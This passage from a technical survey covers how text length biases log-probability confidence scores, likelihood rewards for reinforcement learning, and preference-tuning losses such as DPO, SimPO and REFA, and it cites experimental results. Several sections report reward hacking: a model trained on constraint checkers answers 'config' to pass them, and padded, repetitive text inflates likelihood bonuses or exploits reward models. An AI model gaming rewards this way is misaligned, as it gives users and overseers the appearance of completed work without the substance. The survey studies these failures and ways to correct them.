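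Learned graders can also be biased by length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found a bias against long texts in learned metrics for translation quality, and traced it to the training data. Training a version of MetricX to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying by the length, reduced the bias for texts of more than three segments. The bias probably matters little for single-sentence translations like Vashurin and colleagues', but it would matter for whole documents. Santilli and colleagues add that the language model that supplies the uncertainty score shouldn't also grade the answers, because its errors may then appear in both.

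### From Codex to self-certainty and DeepConf

In its 2021 paper on Codex, an early model for writing programs, OpenAI compared the sum and the average of token log-probabilities for choosing among samples. Choosing the program with the highest average did better than choosing at random, while choosing by the sum could do slightly worse than random, and the average became the usual starting point.

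In an example from *UMAS*, choosing the response with the highest summed log-probability would have picked the wrong answer by a wide margin. The question was how many bond transactions would earn the most interest, and the right option was 10. The shortest response answered 20 and had a sum of −59.7, while two much longer responses chose 10 and had sums of −182.8 and −262.4. However, both long responses had calculated an impossible 200 and then guessed from the listed options, so their low scores were at least partly deserved.

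Newer methods look at the whole next-token distribution instead of only the token that the model chose. Self-certainty, by Kang and colleagues, measures how far that distribution is from uniform at each position and averages the result over all tokens. DeepConf, by Fu and colleagues, uses only the k most probable tokens. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) gives its formula for the confidence at one position:

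C = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + … + log pₖ)

Despite the minus sign, a higher value means more confidence. If k is 2 and the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each, C is 0.69. If they have 0.99 and 0.01, C is 2.31, because the second token is so improbable. In practice, k is often 20.

DeepConf combines these values in several ways that treat length differently. The mean over the whole response can hide a few doubtful steps in a long stretch of routine text. The tail score averages only the last tokens, commonly 2,048, so all longer responses are scored on the same amount of text. Another version takes the lowest average over any window of fixed size. This finds doubtful passages, but a long response has more windows and therefore more chances of a low one, so it would tend to score worse than a shorter response with equally sound reasoning. Averaging the lowest 10% of windows should reduce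 this problem, because the number of windows averaged grows with the length of the response.

The scores then serve as weights in a vote. DeepConf samples many responses, optionally discards the least confident ones, and weights each remaining response's final answer by its confidence. A similar method, Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency, can use the geometric mean of the token probabilities as its raw confidence, according to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026). The probability of the whole response would be useless as a weight, because the shortest response would nearly always outweigh all the others combined. For example, at an average of −0.3 nats per token, a 200-token response and a 300-token response both have a geometric mean of 0.74, but the shorter one is e³⁰, or about 10¹³, times as probable.

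Weights this similar rarely overturn a majority. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested DeepConf's tail and lowest-10% scores with 128 responses per question. The scores changed the outcome of plain majority voting only marginally, except when only the most confident 10% of responses voted. That leaves about 13 votes, compared with about 51 in DeepConf's original experiments, which used 512 responses.

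Choosing a single response by confidence is riskier. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) compared the reasoning quality of each model's most confident response with that of a random one, averaged over six benchmarks. The most confident response scored higher for four of the seven models and lower for the other three. The difference ranged from +0.076 for a small DeepSeek-R1 model to −0.092 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the random responses scored between 0.62 and 0.79. A developer would need to test confidence-based selection on each model before relying on it.

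### What confidence picks out

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether such scores depend on the logic of an answer. They sampled ten responses per question from three models and selected one by average log-probability, average entropy or self-certainty, all of which divide by the number of tokens. They then recomputed the scores with only the question and the current reasoning step in the model's context, leaving out the earlier steps. If the scores tracked whether each step followed from the last, selection should have become much worse.

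Averaged over five tests and the three scores, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 50.0% for Qwen3-8B, from 32.0% to 29.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 32.4% to 32.1% for Phi-3.5-mini. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mostly measure local fluency. Qwen still reached 95.6% on MATH-500 when the question was also hidden, but nearly all of its samples were probably right, so even a bad selection rule would rarely pick a wrong one. Selection could matter more for Llama, whose accuracy on the same test fell from 46.2% to 36.4%. The averages in the paper's text differ from those in its tables, so the small differences deserve little weight. The scores seem to contain some information about reasoning, but much less than people assume when they treat confidence as a sign of sound logic.

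This matters for length because fluent filler doesn't lower a per-token average. The same concern applies to agents, which act in many steps. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) computes DeepConf's averages separately for each action an agent takes, so a long action doesn't outweigh a short one. The paper warns that confidence can still reflect common phrasing instead of progress towards the goal.

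Average log-probability has also been used to choose between models. In *Discovering Expert LLMs via Next-Token Log Probabilities and Supervised Ranking*, Poerwawinata and Qiao had no human grades for a large pool of models, each with its own document collection. They gave a response the top grade if its average log-probability was above −1 and the lowest if it was below −2, then trained a ranking system on these grades. The system scored up to 0.37 on a standard ranking measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for matching questions to responses by meaning. The grades were evidently informative, but Poerwawinata and Qiao caution that they may favour overconfident models. The grades may also favour wordy models, since boilerplate can raise a response's average enough to give it a higher grade.

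## Rewarding a model by the likelihood of a text

When log-probability is the reward in training, the model learns to write text that scores well, so even a small bias in the score can grow. This doesn't happen when log-probability is only used to choose among finished answers, because the model doesn't change. Whether length causes such a bias depends mainly on whether the reward scores a fixed answer that came with the question or the model's own output, whose length the model can change.

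### A reference answer instead of a checker

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to each prompt, and training makes the responses with high rewards more probable. In maths and programming, the reward often comes from a program that checks the final answer and returns 1 or 0. No such program exists for most questions in law, medicine or history.

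A likelihood reward needs only a reference answer, a known good answer to the question. The policy writes its reasoning, the trainer appends the reference answer, and forced scoring gives that answer's probability. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable earns a higher reward. For example, if the reference answer is "6", its probability might be 0.95 after reasoning that ends in "a total of 6 apples" and 0.02 after reasoning that ends in "7 apples".

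Published methods differ in how they turn token probabilities into a reward. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which uses the raw probability. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities. *NOVER* (2025) uses perplexity. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) introduced JEPO, which combines several reasoning samples for the same question. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods with the plain sum and average of the log-probabilities.

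In the table, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the reference answer's n tokens, given the question and the reasoning. G is the number of reasoning samples for the question.

| Reward | Formula | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | P = p₁ × … × pₙ | VeriFree |
| Average token probability | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | RLPR |
| Summed log-probability | S = log P | Log-probability reward |
| Average log-probability | S / n | Log-probability reward, normalised |
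| Adjusted perplexity (lower is better) | exp(−S / (n × N)), where N grows with the length of the reasoning | NOVER |
| Group estimate | log((P₁ + … + P_G) / G) | JEPO |

VeriFree's reward is the probability that the policy, after writing its reasoning, would give exactly the reference answer. A checker that returned 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would give the same reward on average. This equivalence holds only if a single string counts as correct. Computing the probability directly avoids the randomness of sampling an answer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that this never makes the training signal noisier. They trained on about 61,000 questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens. This raised the base version of Qwen3-8B from 59.8% to 67.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Training with a separate checker model reached 65.9%.

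RLPR averages the token probabilities because one improbable token can make their product tiny. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of 0.0063. Raising the 0.01 to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, but the average only rises from 0.54 to 0.55. This insensitivity can also be a weakness. Tokens at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001 have a higher average than three tokens at 0.55, although the policy would almost never write the answer that contains the 0.001 token. If that token is the digit that makes the answer right, the average gives the worse reasoning a higher reward.

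RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The subtracted score is the same for all samples for a question, so subtracting it doesn't affect a method that only compares those samples with each other. Clipping does affect such a method, because every sample whose reasoning lowers the reference answer's score gets zero.

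NOVER's formula depends on the length of the reasoning, which the policy controls. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the divisor N as 1 plus the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens, with a minimum of 1. With natural logarithms, N is 3.3 for 10 tokens and 6.7 for 300. If the reference answer averages −1 nat per token after the short reasoning, the long reasoning scores better as long as its average stays above −2.03. On its own, this would strongly favour long reasoning. NOVER adds a separate reward for short reasoning, but only when that reasoning also makes the reference answer more predictable.

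JEPO starts from the probability that the policy gives the reference answer, averaged over all the reasoning it might write. The average of the samples' log-probabilities underestimates the logarithm of that probability, so JEPO averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. A sample's credit is the group estimate minus the estimate from the other samples. Suppose four samples give a reference answer summed log-probabilities of −290, −300, −305 and −310. JEPO gives the best sample a credit of +9.7 and the other three −0.3 each. The plain log-probability reward, with the average of the other three subtracted, gives +15.0, +1.7, −5.0 and −11.7. With long reference answers, JEPO therefore hardly distinguishes between the samples below the best one.

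### Two pieces of reasoning before a 300-token answer

Suppose the same 300-token reference answer follows two pieces of reasoning. Each token in the answer has a log-probability of −1.0 after reasoning A and −0.9 after reasoning B.

| Reward | After A | After B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹¹⁸ |
| Average token probability | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
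| Summed log-probability | −300 | −270 | 30 |
| Average log-probability | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

Reasoning B makes the reference answer about 10¹³ times as probable, but when the reward is the raw probability, both rewards and their difference are practically zero. In 32-bit arithmetic they are exactly zero.

A small change in P equals P times the change in log P, so training on P instead of log P multiplies every update by P. This factor does little harm for a short answer with a probability of 0.3, but it shrinks the update for the 300-token answer to almost nothing. Dividing P by 300 would not help, because the result is still practically zero. Taking the 300th root would help, but that gives the exponential of the average log-probability, so it relies on the same change of scale as the logarithm.

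Some training methods also divide the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples. In exact arithmetic, this would scale even differences of 10⁻¹¹⁸ up to a normal size, but nearly all the credit would then go to the single best sample. If the probabilities have underflowed to zero, the differences between them are lost and dividing can't recover them.

### Short answers, where most rewards work

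Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. Two of their datasets, MATH and DeepScaleR, contain maths problems with short final answers. The other two, NuminaProof (proofs) and Alpaca (general instructions with responses), have mostly long answers. For every reward except JEPO, they compared each reasoning sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples for the same question, without dividing the difference by the standard deviation.

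These are the accuracies on the short-answer datasets, in per cent, when the model picks the most probable token at each step:

| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Exact match, 1 or 0 | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Raw probability | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
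| Summed log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7 | 56.1 | 32.2 | 38.1 |

The likelihood rewards did about as well as the exact-match reward or slightly better, and none of them was clearly the best. Each figure averages only two training runs. Supervised fine-tuning, which trained the models to give the reference answer without reasoning first, gave accuracies between 9.9% and 18.3%, so the reasoning was essential.

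The choice of reward mattered more when the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1. On DeepScaleR, Llama scored 28.5% at this temperature after training on the raw probability, but only 18.0% after training on the summed log-probability. The logarithm heavily penalises a model that gives the right answer almost no probability, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer, and random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. Spreading probability this way also improves perplexity. For Llama on MATH, the perplexity of the reference answers was 2.2 with the summed log-probability, 7.1 with the raw probability and 13.9 with exact match.

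Zhou and colleagues also object that methods using log-probability rewards train the policy directly to write the reference answer, as well as rewarding the reasoning. This direct training is equally strong regardless of the reasoning. If the reasoning ends in "7 apples" and the reference answer is "6", the policy still learns to answer "6". VeriFree multiplies this part of the update by P, so bad reasoning contributes little. The objection is sensible, but the accuracies in the table suggest that the effect does little harm on maths problems.

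Yu and colleagues report a much larger difference between rewards. Replacing RLPR's average token probability with the likelihood of the whole answer cut accuracy from 55.4% to 33.5% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, and from 56.5% to 34.2% on Minerva, a maths test. Both results are below the untrained model's scores. Their training data had no seven-token limit, so vanishing probabilities may explain much of the drop. However, it is unclear whether the likelihood they tested was the product of the token probabilities or its nth root. Their formula includes the root, but they also write that a tenfold change in one token's probability changes the reward tenfold, which is true only without the root.

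A likelihood reward can also give too little credit to reasoning that leads to a correct answer in different words. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, notes this problem but reports good overall results for RLPR. On general questions, RLPR's reward separated right responses from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based checker and 0.69 for a checker model. Those figures come from hand-graded responses to only 50 questions.

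*SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker result from rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model with its own scores for an expert's answer. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target, the model solved 2.2% of the puzzles, compared with 57.7% when the reward came from a program that checked its answers. Many puzzles have several solutions and a single reference covers only one, but that can't explain the whole gap, because supervised fine-tuning on the experts' answers reached 40.7%.

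### Long answers, where the reasoning disappears

For the long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well each trained model predicted reference answers that it had not seen in training. The table gives the average log-probability per token, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. The numbers in brackets include about five formatting tokens.

| Reward | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
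|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.287 (474) | −1.184 (226) | −1.349 (134) | −1.397 (84) |
| Raw probability | −1.286 (470) | −1.186 (225) | −1.577 (59) | −1.298 (17) |
| Average token probability | −1.116 (9) | −1.022 (10) | −0.951 (9) | −0.899 (15) |
| Summed log-probability | −1.112 (9) | −1.017 (5) | −0.940 (14) | −0.890 (17) |
| Average log-probability | −1.118 (9) | −1.024 (9) | −0.945 (14) | −0.893 (14) |
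| JEPO | −1.110 (34) | −1.022 (14) | −0.944 (15) | −0.898 (17) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.113 (5) | −1.017 (5) | −0.938 (5) | −0.891 (5) |

Rewarding the raw probability had almost no effect on proofs, as expected from the 300-token example. On Alpaca, it made Llama worse and Qwen slightly better. Nearly all of the signal there probably came from the dataset's few short answers.

The log-probability rewards worked on all four datasets, but on long answers they only matched supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reasoning. The models matched it by dropping most of their reasoning, which shrank from between 84 and 474 tokens to about ten. The comparison measures only how predictable the reference answers were. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not grade the models' own long answers, so the results don't show whether those answers became more accurate or more useful.

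The reasoning shrank just as much when the reward was the plain sum, so dividing by length did not cause the shrinkage. Before training, reference answers tended to have lower log-probabilities after longer reasoning, so the reward at first favoured short reasoning. Reasoning also shrank on the maths problems, but it grew back during training, to between 299 and 533 tokens with the log-probability rewards.

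Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried several ways to keep the reasoning long. They penalised the policy for moving away from the starting model and for reasoning below a minimum length. Both penalties preserved the reasoning but made the reference answers less predictable. In another attempt, they first trained a model to predict the answers when they followed its own untrained reasoning. Its reasoning then settled at around 100 to 200 tokens, but the result only matched supervised fine-tuning.

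One possible explanation is that credit is harder to assign across hundreds of reasoning tokens than across a few. Another is that a long answer lets the model work things out internally while processing it. Forced scoring may also leave the reasoning little to contribute, because by the middle of a proof the model has already seen half of the reference answer, which is usually a better guide to the next line than its own reasoning. Direct Reasoning Optimization, a method that Yang, Fu and colleagues describe, addresses this by giving more weight to the reference tokens whose probabilities vary most between reasoning samples.

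In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, JEPO eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers, after about ten times as much training, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The failure of reasoning on long answers may therefore be partly due to too little training.

### Why dividing by length changed so little

On long answers, switching the reward from the raw probability to its logarithm improved the average log-probability by 0.17 to 0.64 nats per token. Dividing the logarithm by length then lowered that average by 0.003 to 0.006. The division made so little difference because all the reasoning samples for one question share one reference answer, so each sample's log-probability is divided by the same length and the samples stay in the same order. But when people rank candidate answers of different lengths, the division can change the winner.

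When the reference answer is fixed, dividing its log-probability by its length only changes how much each question counts in training. Suppose better reasoning raises the log-probability of every reference token by 0.1 nats. With the sum, the reward rises by 0.3 for a 3-token reference answer and by 30 for a 300-token one. With the average, it rises by 0.1 for both. The sum therefore gives much more weight to questions with long reference answers, but neither reward encourages the policy to write longer or shorter answers.

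Even this difference disappears in GRPO, a common training method that subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For sample i,

(Sᵢ/n − mean(S)/n) / (sd(S)/n) = (Sᵢ − mean(S)) / sd(S)

The length n cancels exactly, so the sum and the average give the same update to the reasoning. Yu and colleagues also call length normalisation redundant for GRPO, but add that it could be crucial for methods that don't normalise within groups.

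Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, used this combination of a summed log-probability and GRPO, with no correction for length. Their model averaged 31.49% across seven maths and science tests, almost the same as the 31.48% from a reward of 1 or 0. Across four general tests, it scored 36.37% against 34.56%.

The cancellation applies only to the part of the update that trains the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' log-probability rewards also train the reference answer directly, and long answers still count for more in that part when the reward is the sum. The cancellation also depends on dividing by the standard deviation. SoftmaxGRPO, which Hernandez and colleagues propose, instead weights each sample by exp(R/τ), where R is the reward and τ is a setting, often 0.3. Dividing by length would matter a great deal with this method. For reasoning A and B above, the sums differ by 30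 nats, so B would get about 10⁴³ times A's weight. The averages differ by 0.1, so B would get only 1.4 times A's weight.

### When the model chooses the text that earns the reward

When a model is rewarded for the likelihood of its own output, the length n is not fixed. Yang, Fu and colleagues describe several such rewards, which need no reference answer but assume that confidence is a sign of correctness. One uses the summed log-probability of the whole response, which the policy can raise by answering correctly with confidence, but also by stopping early. Another, Intuitor, uses self-certainty averaged over tokens, which removes the direct penalty for each extra token but can reward confident filler. Yang, Fu and colleagues report gains in maths and programming from these kinds of rewards, but warn that long training can make a model overconfident and damage its reasoning.

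Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) show in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* how badly the average can fail. They studied requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A model trained only on these checks can pass them without answering the request. In one example, the user asked for an explanation of a computer function, without using any word more than five times. The trained model answered "config", which passed the check.

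Bayes' rule suggests what the checker leaves out. If x is the request, c the constraints and y the response, then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x)

The last term is the same for every response. The checker stands in for log p(c | y, x), but nothing in its reward represents log p(y | x), which measures how natural the response is as an answer to the request alone. Yoon and colleagues therefore added a likelihood bonus of 0.1 × exp(average log-probability) to the reward of responses that passed at least one check. They computed the log-probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the policy could raise them only by changing its text.

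These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B. Another language model graded quality from 1 to 10.

| Training | Constraints met | Quality | Average log-probability | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the bonus, the average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, as intended, but responses became more than three times as long and quality fell by half. The text had become highly repetitive, with the share of distinct two-token sequences falling from 0.713 to 0.177. Yoon and colleagues call this likelihood inflation.

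Multiplying the average log-probability by the average length gives a rough total of −730 nats before training and −1,140 after it. The responses had become far less probable as whole texts while scoring much better per token. Adding a passage more predictable than the rest of a text has this effect, and the totals are consistent with about 1,200 extra tokens at −0.35 nats each. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens and might have grown further without that limit. Using the summed log-probability as the reward would have penalised the repetition, but also every useful detail.

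The bonus rose only from about 0.02 to 0.05, on a scale where passing every check earned 1. GRPO may explain why it had such a large effect. When all the samples for a prompt pass the same number of checks, only the bonus distinguishes them, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that small difference count as much as a large one. Shrinking a biased bonus may therefore give less protection than expected.

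### CALIF's limits on the likelihood

Yoon and colleagues' alternative, CALIF, rewards a response for having a normal likelihood instead of the highest possible one. Before training, the model writes one response to the request with its constraints and another to the request alone. The frozen model scores both as answers to the request alone, and their average log-probabilities become a lower and an upper limit. During training, a response gets one of three rewards:

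- **Below the lower limit:** the checker's reward, with no bonus.
- **Between the limits:** the checker's reward plus 0.1, if it passed at least one check.
- **Above the upper limit:** zero, even if it passed every check.

Suppose the limits are −1.6 and −0.9 nats per token. A response that passes every check earns 1 if its average log-probability is −2.5, 1.1 if it is −1.2, and nothing if it is −0.4. The policy now gets no reward if repetition pushes the average above the upper limit. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, CALIF drops the bonus, but responses above the upper limit still earn nothing.

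Both limits are necessary. Removing the lower one reduced quality to 2.16 and shortened responses to 106 tokens, while removing the upper one reduced quality to 3.51 and lengthened responses to 780 tokens. Their exact positions mattered less. When the researchers estimated the limits from eight responses of each kind and narrowed or widened the range, quality stayed between 4.00 and 4.04.

Across five model set-ups with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, CALIF raised the share of constraints met from 27.0% to 34.6% and kept quality at 4.59, compared with 4.51 before training. Training on the checker alone raised the share to 44.9% but cut quality to 2.96. CALIF therefore achieved less than half of that gain, but its responses still answered the request. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well than CALIF. For Qwen3-1.7B, a penalty large enough to restore the original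 quality left the share of constraints met at 23.0%, less than one point above where it started.

CALIF still uses the per-token average, so a model could get the bonus for a response just below the lower limit by adding predictable filler. Once the response is within the range, more filler doesn't increase the reward, and too much removes it entirely. In the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B's responses grew by only 65 tokens, and the share of their two-token sequences that were distinct was nearly as high as before training.

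## Sums and averages in preference tuning and policy updates

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, after a person or another model has judged which is better. The two answers usually differ in length, so the choice between summing and averaging log-probabilities matters more than when every reasoning sample shares one reference answer. The same choice arises in reinforcement learning when a trainer measures how far the policy has moved since it generated a response.

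### The reward implied by DPO

The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model R on the pairs. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ is

σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then maximizes the average value of R(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over policies π. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes differences from it. The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β).

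Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this formula for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the best policy's probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it sums over all possible texts, but it is the same for both answers and cancels in the comparison. If r is an answer's log-ratio, log π − log π_ref, the loss for a pair is

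−log σ(β × (r of the preferred answer − r of the rejected answer))

The policy can therefore learn directly from the pairs, without a reward model.

An answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Before training, it is zero for a text of any length because the policy and the reference model are identical, so DPO starts without the length bias of a summed log-probability. Length can affect the comparison once training changes the policy. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 50, and β is 0.1. If an update raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.02 nats, the rewards (β times the log-ratios) become 0.4 and 0.1. The implied probability that the preferred answer wins rises from 50% to 57%, even though every token's log-probability rose by the same amount. With averaged log-ratios, it would have stayed at 50%.

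If the 50-token answer is the preferred one, lowering every token's log-probability by 0.02 nats gives the same 57%. The loss falls even though the preferred answer becomes 37% as probable as before.

Parts of the preferred answer can also lose probability when both answers are the same length. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of structured records that differ by only a few tokens. They show that DPO's total margin can improve while the tokens that make the preferred record correct become less likely. To correct this, they add a likelihood term for preferred tokens the model is unsure about. Averaging would not help because, like summing, it weights all tokens in an answer equally.

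### Averages in 2024

SimPO, by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability as the reward. With S for a summed log-probability and n for a number of tokens, its loss is

−log σ(β × S₁/n₁ − β × S₂/n₂ − γ)

where answer 1 is the preferred one and γ is a margin by which it should win. Without a reference model to cancel the length effect, some correction is necessary, and SimPO relies on the average.

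In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues at Cohere (2024) keep the reference model and average the log-ratios. To justify this, they take the geometric mean of the reference model's token probabilities, rescale the results into a proper distribution, find the best policy relative to that distribution, and then undo the averaging. The implied reward is DPO's log-ratio divided by the number of tokens, plus a constant that again cancels.

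They tested the change on summaries of Reddit posts, using Llama 2 7B with DPO and a related method, IPO. A reward model chose the better summary in each training pair and graded the results. Over the first one and a half passes through the data, the averaged versions earned higher rewards for summaries of a given length. Later, all the versions began to exploit the reward model. The averaged ones did so more, producing summaries that ended in long strings of punctuation.

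Averaging also changes the scale of β. According to the paper's text, the best β for the averaged versions is ten times the original, but the values in its appendix differ by a factor of thirty (3 versus 0.1 for DPO, and 0.3 versus 0.01 for IPO). A factor of around thirty makes sense for summaries a few dozen tokens long, because dividing by length shrinks the log-ratio by about that much.

### When the judge prefers long answers

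Length affects preference tuning in two ways. Judges, especially language models, tend to prefer long answers, so more of the winning answers in the preference pairs are long. The log-probability used as the reward also depends on length. This second effect can strengthen or weaken the first, and the direction may be counterintuitive.

In all these losses, a pair's influence on training is σ(−m), where m is the preferred answer's reward minus the other answer's reward and any required margin. So pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little influence. Suppose a 200-token answer averages −0.9 nats per token and a 50-token answer averages −1.0. The table uses β = 0.1 for the first two rewards, and β = 2 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO.

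| Reward | Influence if the judge preferred the long answer | Influence if the judge preferred the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability, no reference model | 1.00 | 0.000002 |
| DPO, at the start of training | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SimPO | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The sum of log-probabilities scores the shorter answer in a pair far higher. When the judge also prefers the shorter answer, the model has nothing left to learn from the pair, so nearly all the training comes from pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer. A reward biased towards short text therefore reinforces a judge's preference for long text. The average has a mild bias towards long text, so it partly offsets that preference.

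Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, gives a different reason for averaging. If a judge model's reward is a text's length times some underlying quality per token, then training the average log-probability to match that quality should remove the judge's length bias. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and says it was worked backwards from its conclusion. Taken literally, it has the wrong sign, because average log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by the length gives a reward that falls with length. Adding a constant c to the quality fixes this by making the judge's reward S + cn, a sum with a per-token bonus, and the constant cancels when two averages are compared. But averaging doesn't change the labels, so a pair in which the judge picked a padded answer still teaches the model to pad.

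A reward that rises with length can undermine DPO's derivation because, as Malladi points out, the sum Z(x) may be infinite. Suppose the reward rises by 0.001 per token, β is 0.1, and the reference model stops with probability 1/200 at each token. Each added token multiplies the reward's factor in the sum by e^0.01 and the chance of reaching that length by about e^−0.005, so the sum diverges and no best policy exists. In practice, a limit on output length prevents this.

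### Cutting poor answers short

Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) argue in *REFA* that averaged rewards create a new shortcut. They found that average log-probability tends to rise with length for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on a large preference dataset. Training lowers this average for rejected answers, and shorter answers tend to have lower averages, so they conclude that a model can satisfy the objective by ending poor answers early instead of learning what is wrong with them.

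Their proof treats the length of a rejected answer as something training can change directly, but rejected answers are fixed texts during an update, so the shortcut has to work through the end-of-text token. If the model moves 90% of its probability to that token halfway through a rejected answer, the token that actually comes next loses a factor of ten in probability, or 2.3 nats. That lowers the average of a 100-token answer by 0.023, and the model may then stop early in its own writing. But moving the probability to any other wrong token would lower the average equally, and the same move would also lower a sum, so the argument shows that truncation is possible but not that averages favour it.

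REFA's remedy penalises the end token directly. For each answer to a prompt, it adds to the loss

λ × P(end token where the answer stops) × (length of the longest answer − length of this answer)

If the longest answer has 400 tokens, a 100-token answer that ends with probability 0.8 receives a penalty of 240λ, and the longest receives none. The penalty applies to both preferred and rejected answers, so it encourages length in general. In tests on Mistral-7B, answers grew longer as λ rose, and a moderate value of 0.00005 gave the best overall results. Gupta and colleagues also offer versions that shorten answers or steer them towards a token budget.

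The main loss also differs from SimPO's in that it compares a set of good answers with a set of bad ones. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with a baseline answer. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% |
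| REFA, one round | 49.7% | 50.7% |
| REFA, first of three rounds | 37.4% | 38.7% |
| REFA, second of three rounds | 47.9% | 50.8% |
| REFA, third of three rounds | 52.2% | 60.3% |

REFA's single-round lead over SimPO is 10.2 points before adjusting for length and 5.0 after, so about half of the lead seems to come from longer answers. Over the three rounds, the gap between REFA's plain and length-controlled win rates grows from 1.3 to 8.1 points, which suggests that the model increasingly benefited from the judge's preference for longer answers. The SimPO figures come from an earlier paper, and REFA also learns from more answers per prompt, so the table can't isolate the effect of the end-token penalty. On the base version of Mistral-7B, the main form of REFA beat SimPO by 1.3 points on the length-controlled win rate but trailed it slightly on the plain win rate.

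### Training on a preference for short answers

Developers of reasoning models now often want shorter outputs, and preference pairs can teach this directly. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answer each maths question 16 times. They kept only the questions it always got right, and used the shortest answer to each as the preferred response and the longest as the rejected one. Because both answers are correct, the pairs separate length from correctness.

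After 50 training steps, DPO had shortened answers on MATH-500 by 33% and SimPO by 11%. On the easier problems of GSM8K, DPO shortened them by 37%, while SimPO left them almost unchanged, with 1,677 tokens before training and 1,687 after. The difference may not be due to SimPO's averaging, because SimPO also ran at a tenth of DPO's learning rate. In addition, the training limited texts to about 2,300 tokens, and the preferred answers alone averaged 2,232, so many rejected answers were presumably cut off. This may have left the two answers in a pair nearly equal in length.

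Hong and colleagues blame a different term for the weak results of some other methods. Ordinary fine-tuning, and a preference method called ORPO, include a likelihood term that raises the preferred answer's probability regardless of the rejected one. If p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, this term can be written as

−log p = −log σ(log(p / (1 − p)))

It has the form of a Bradley–Terry contest against a fixed opponent with p = 0.5. Their method, length-controlled preference optimisation (LCPO), puts the rejected answer in the opponent's place:

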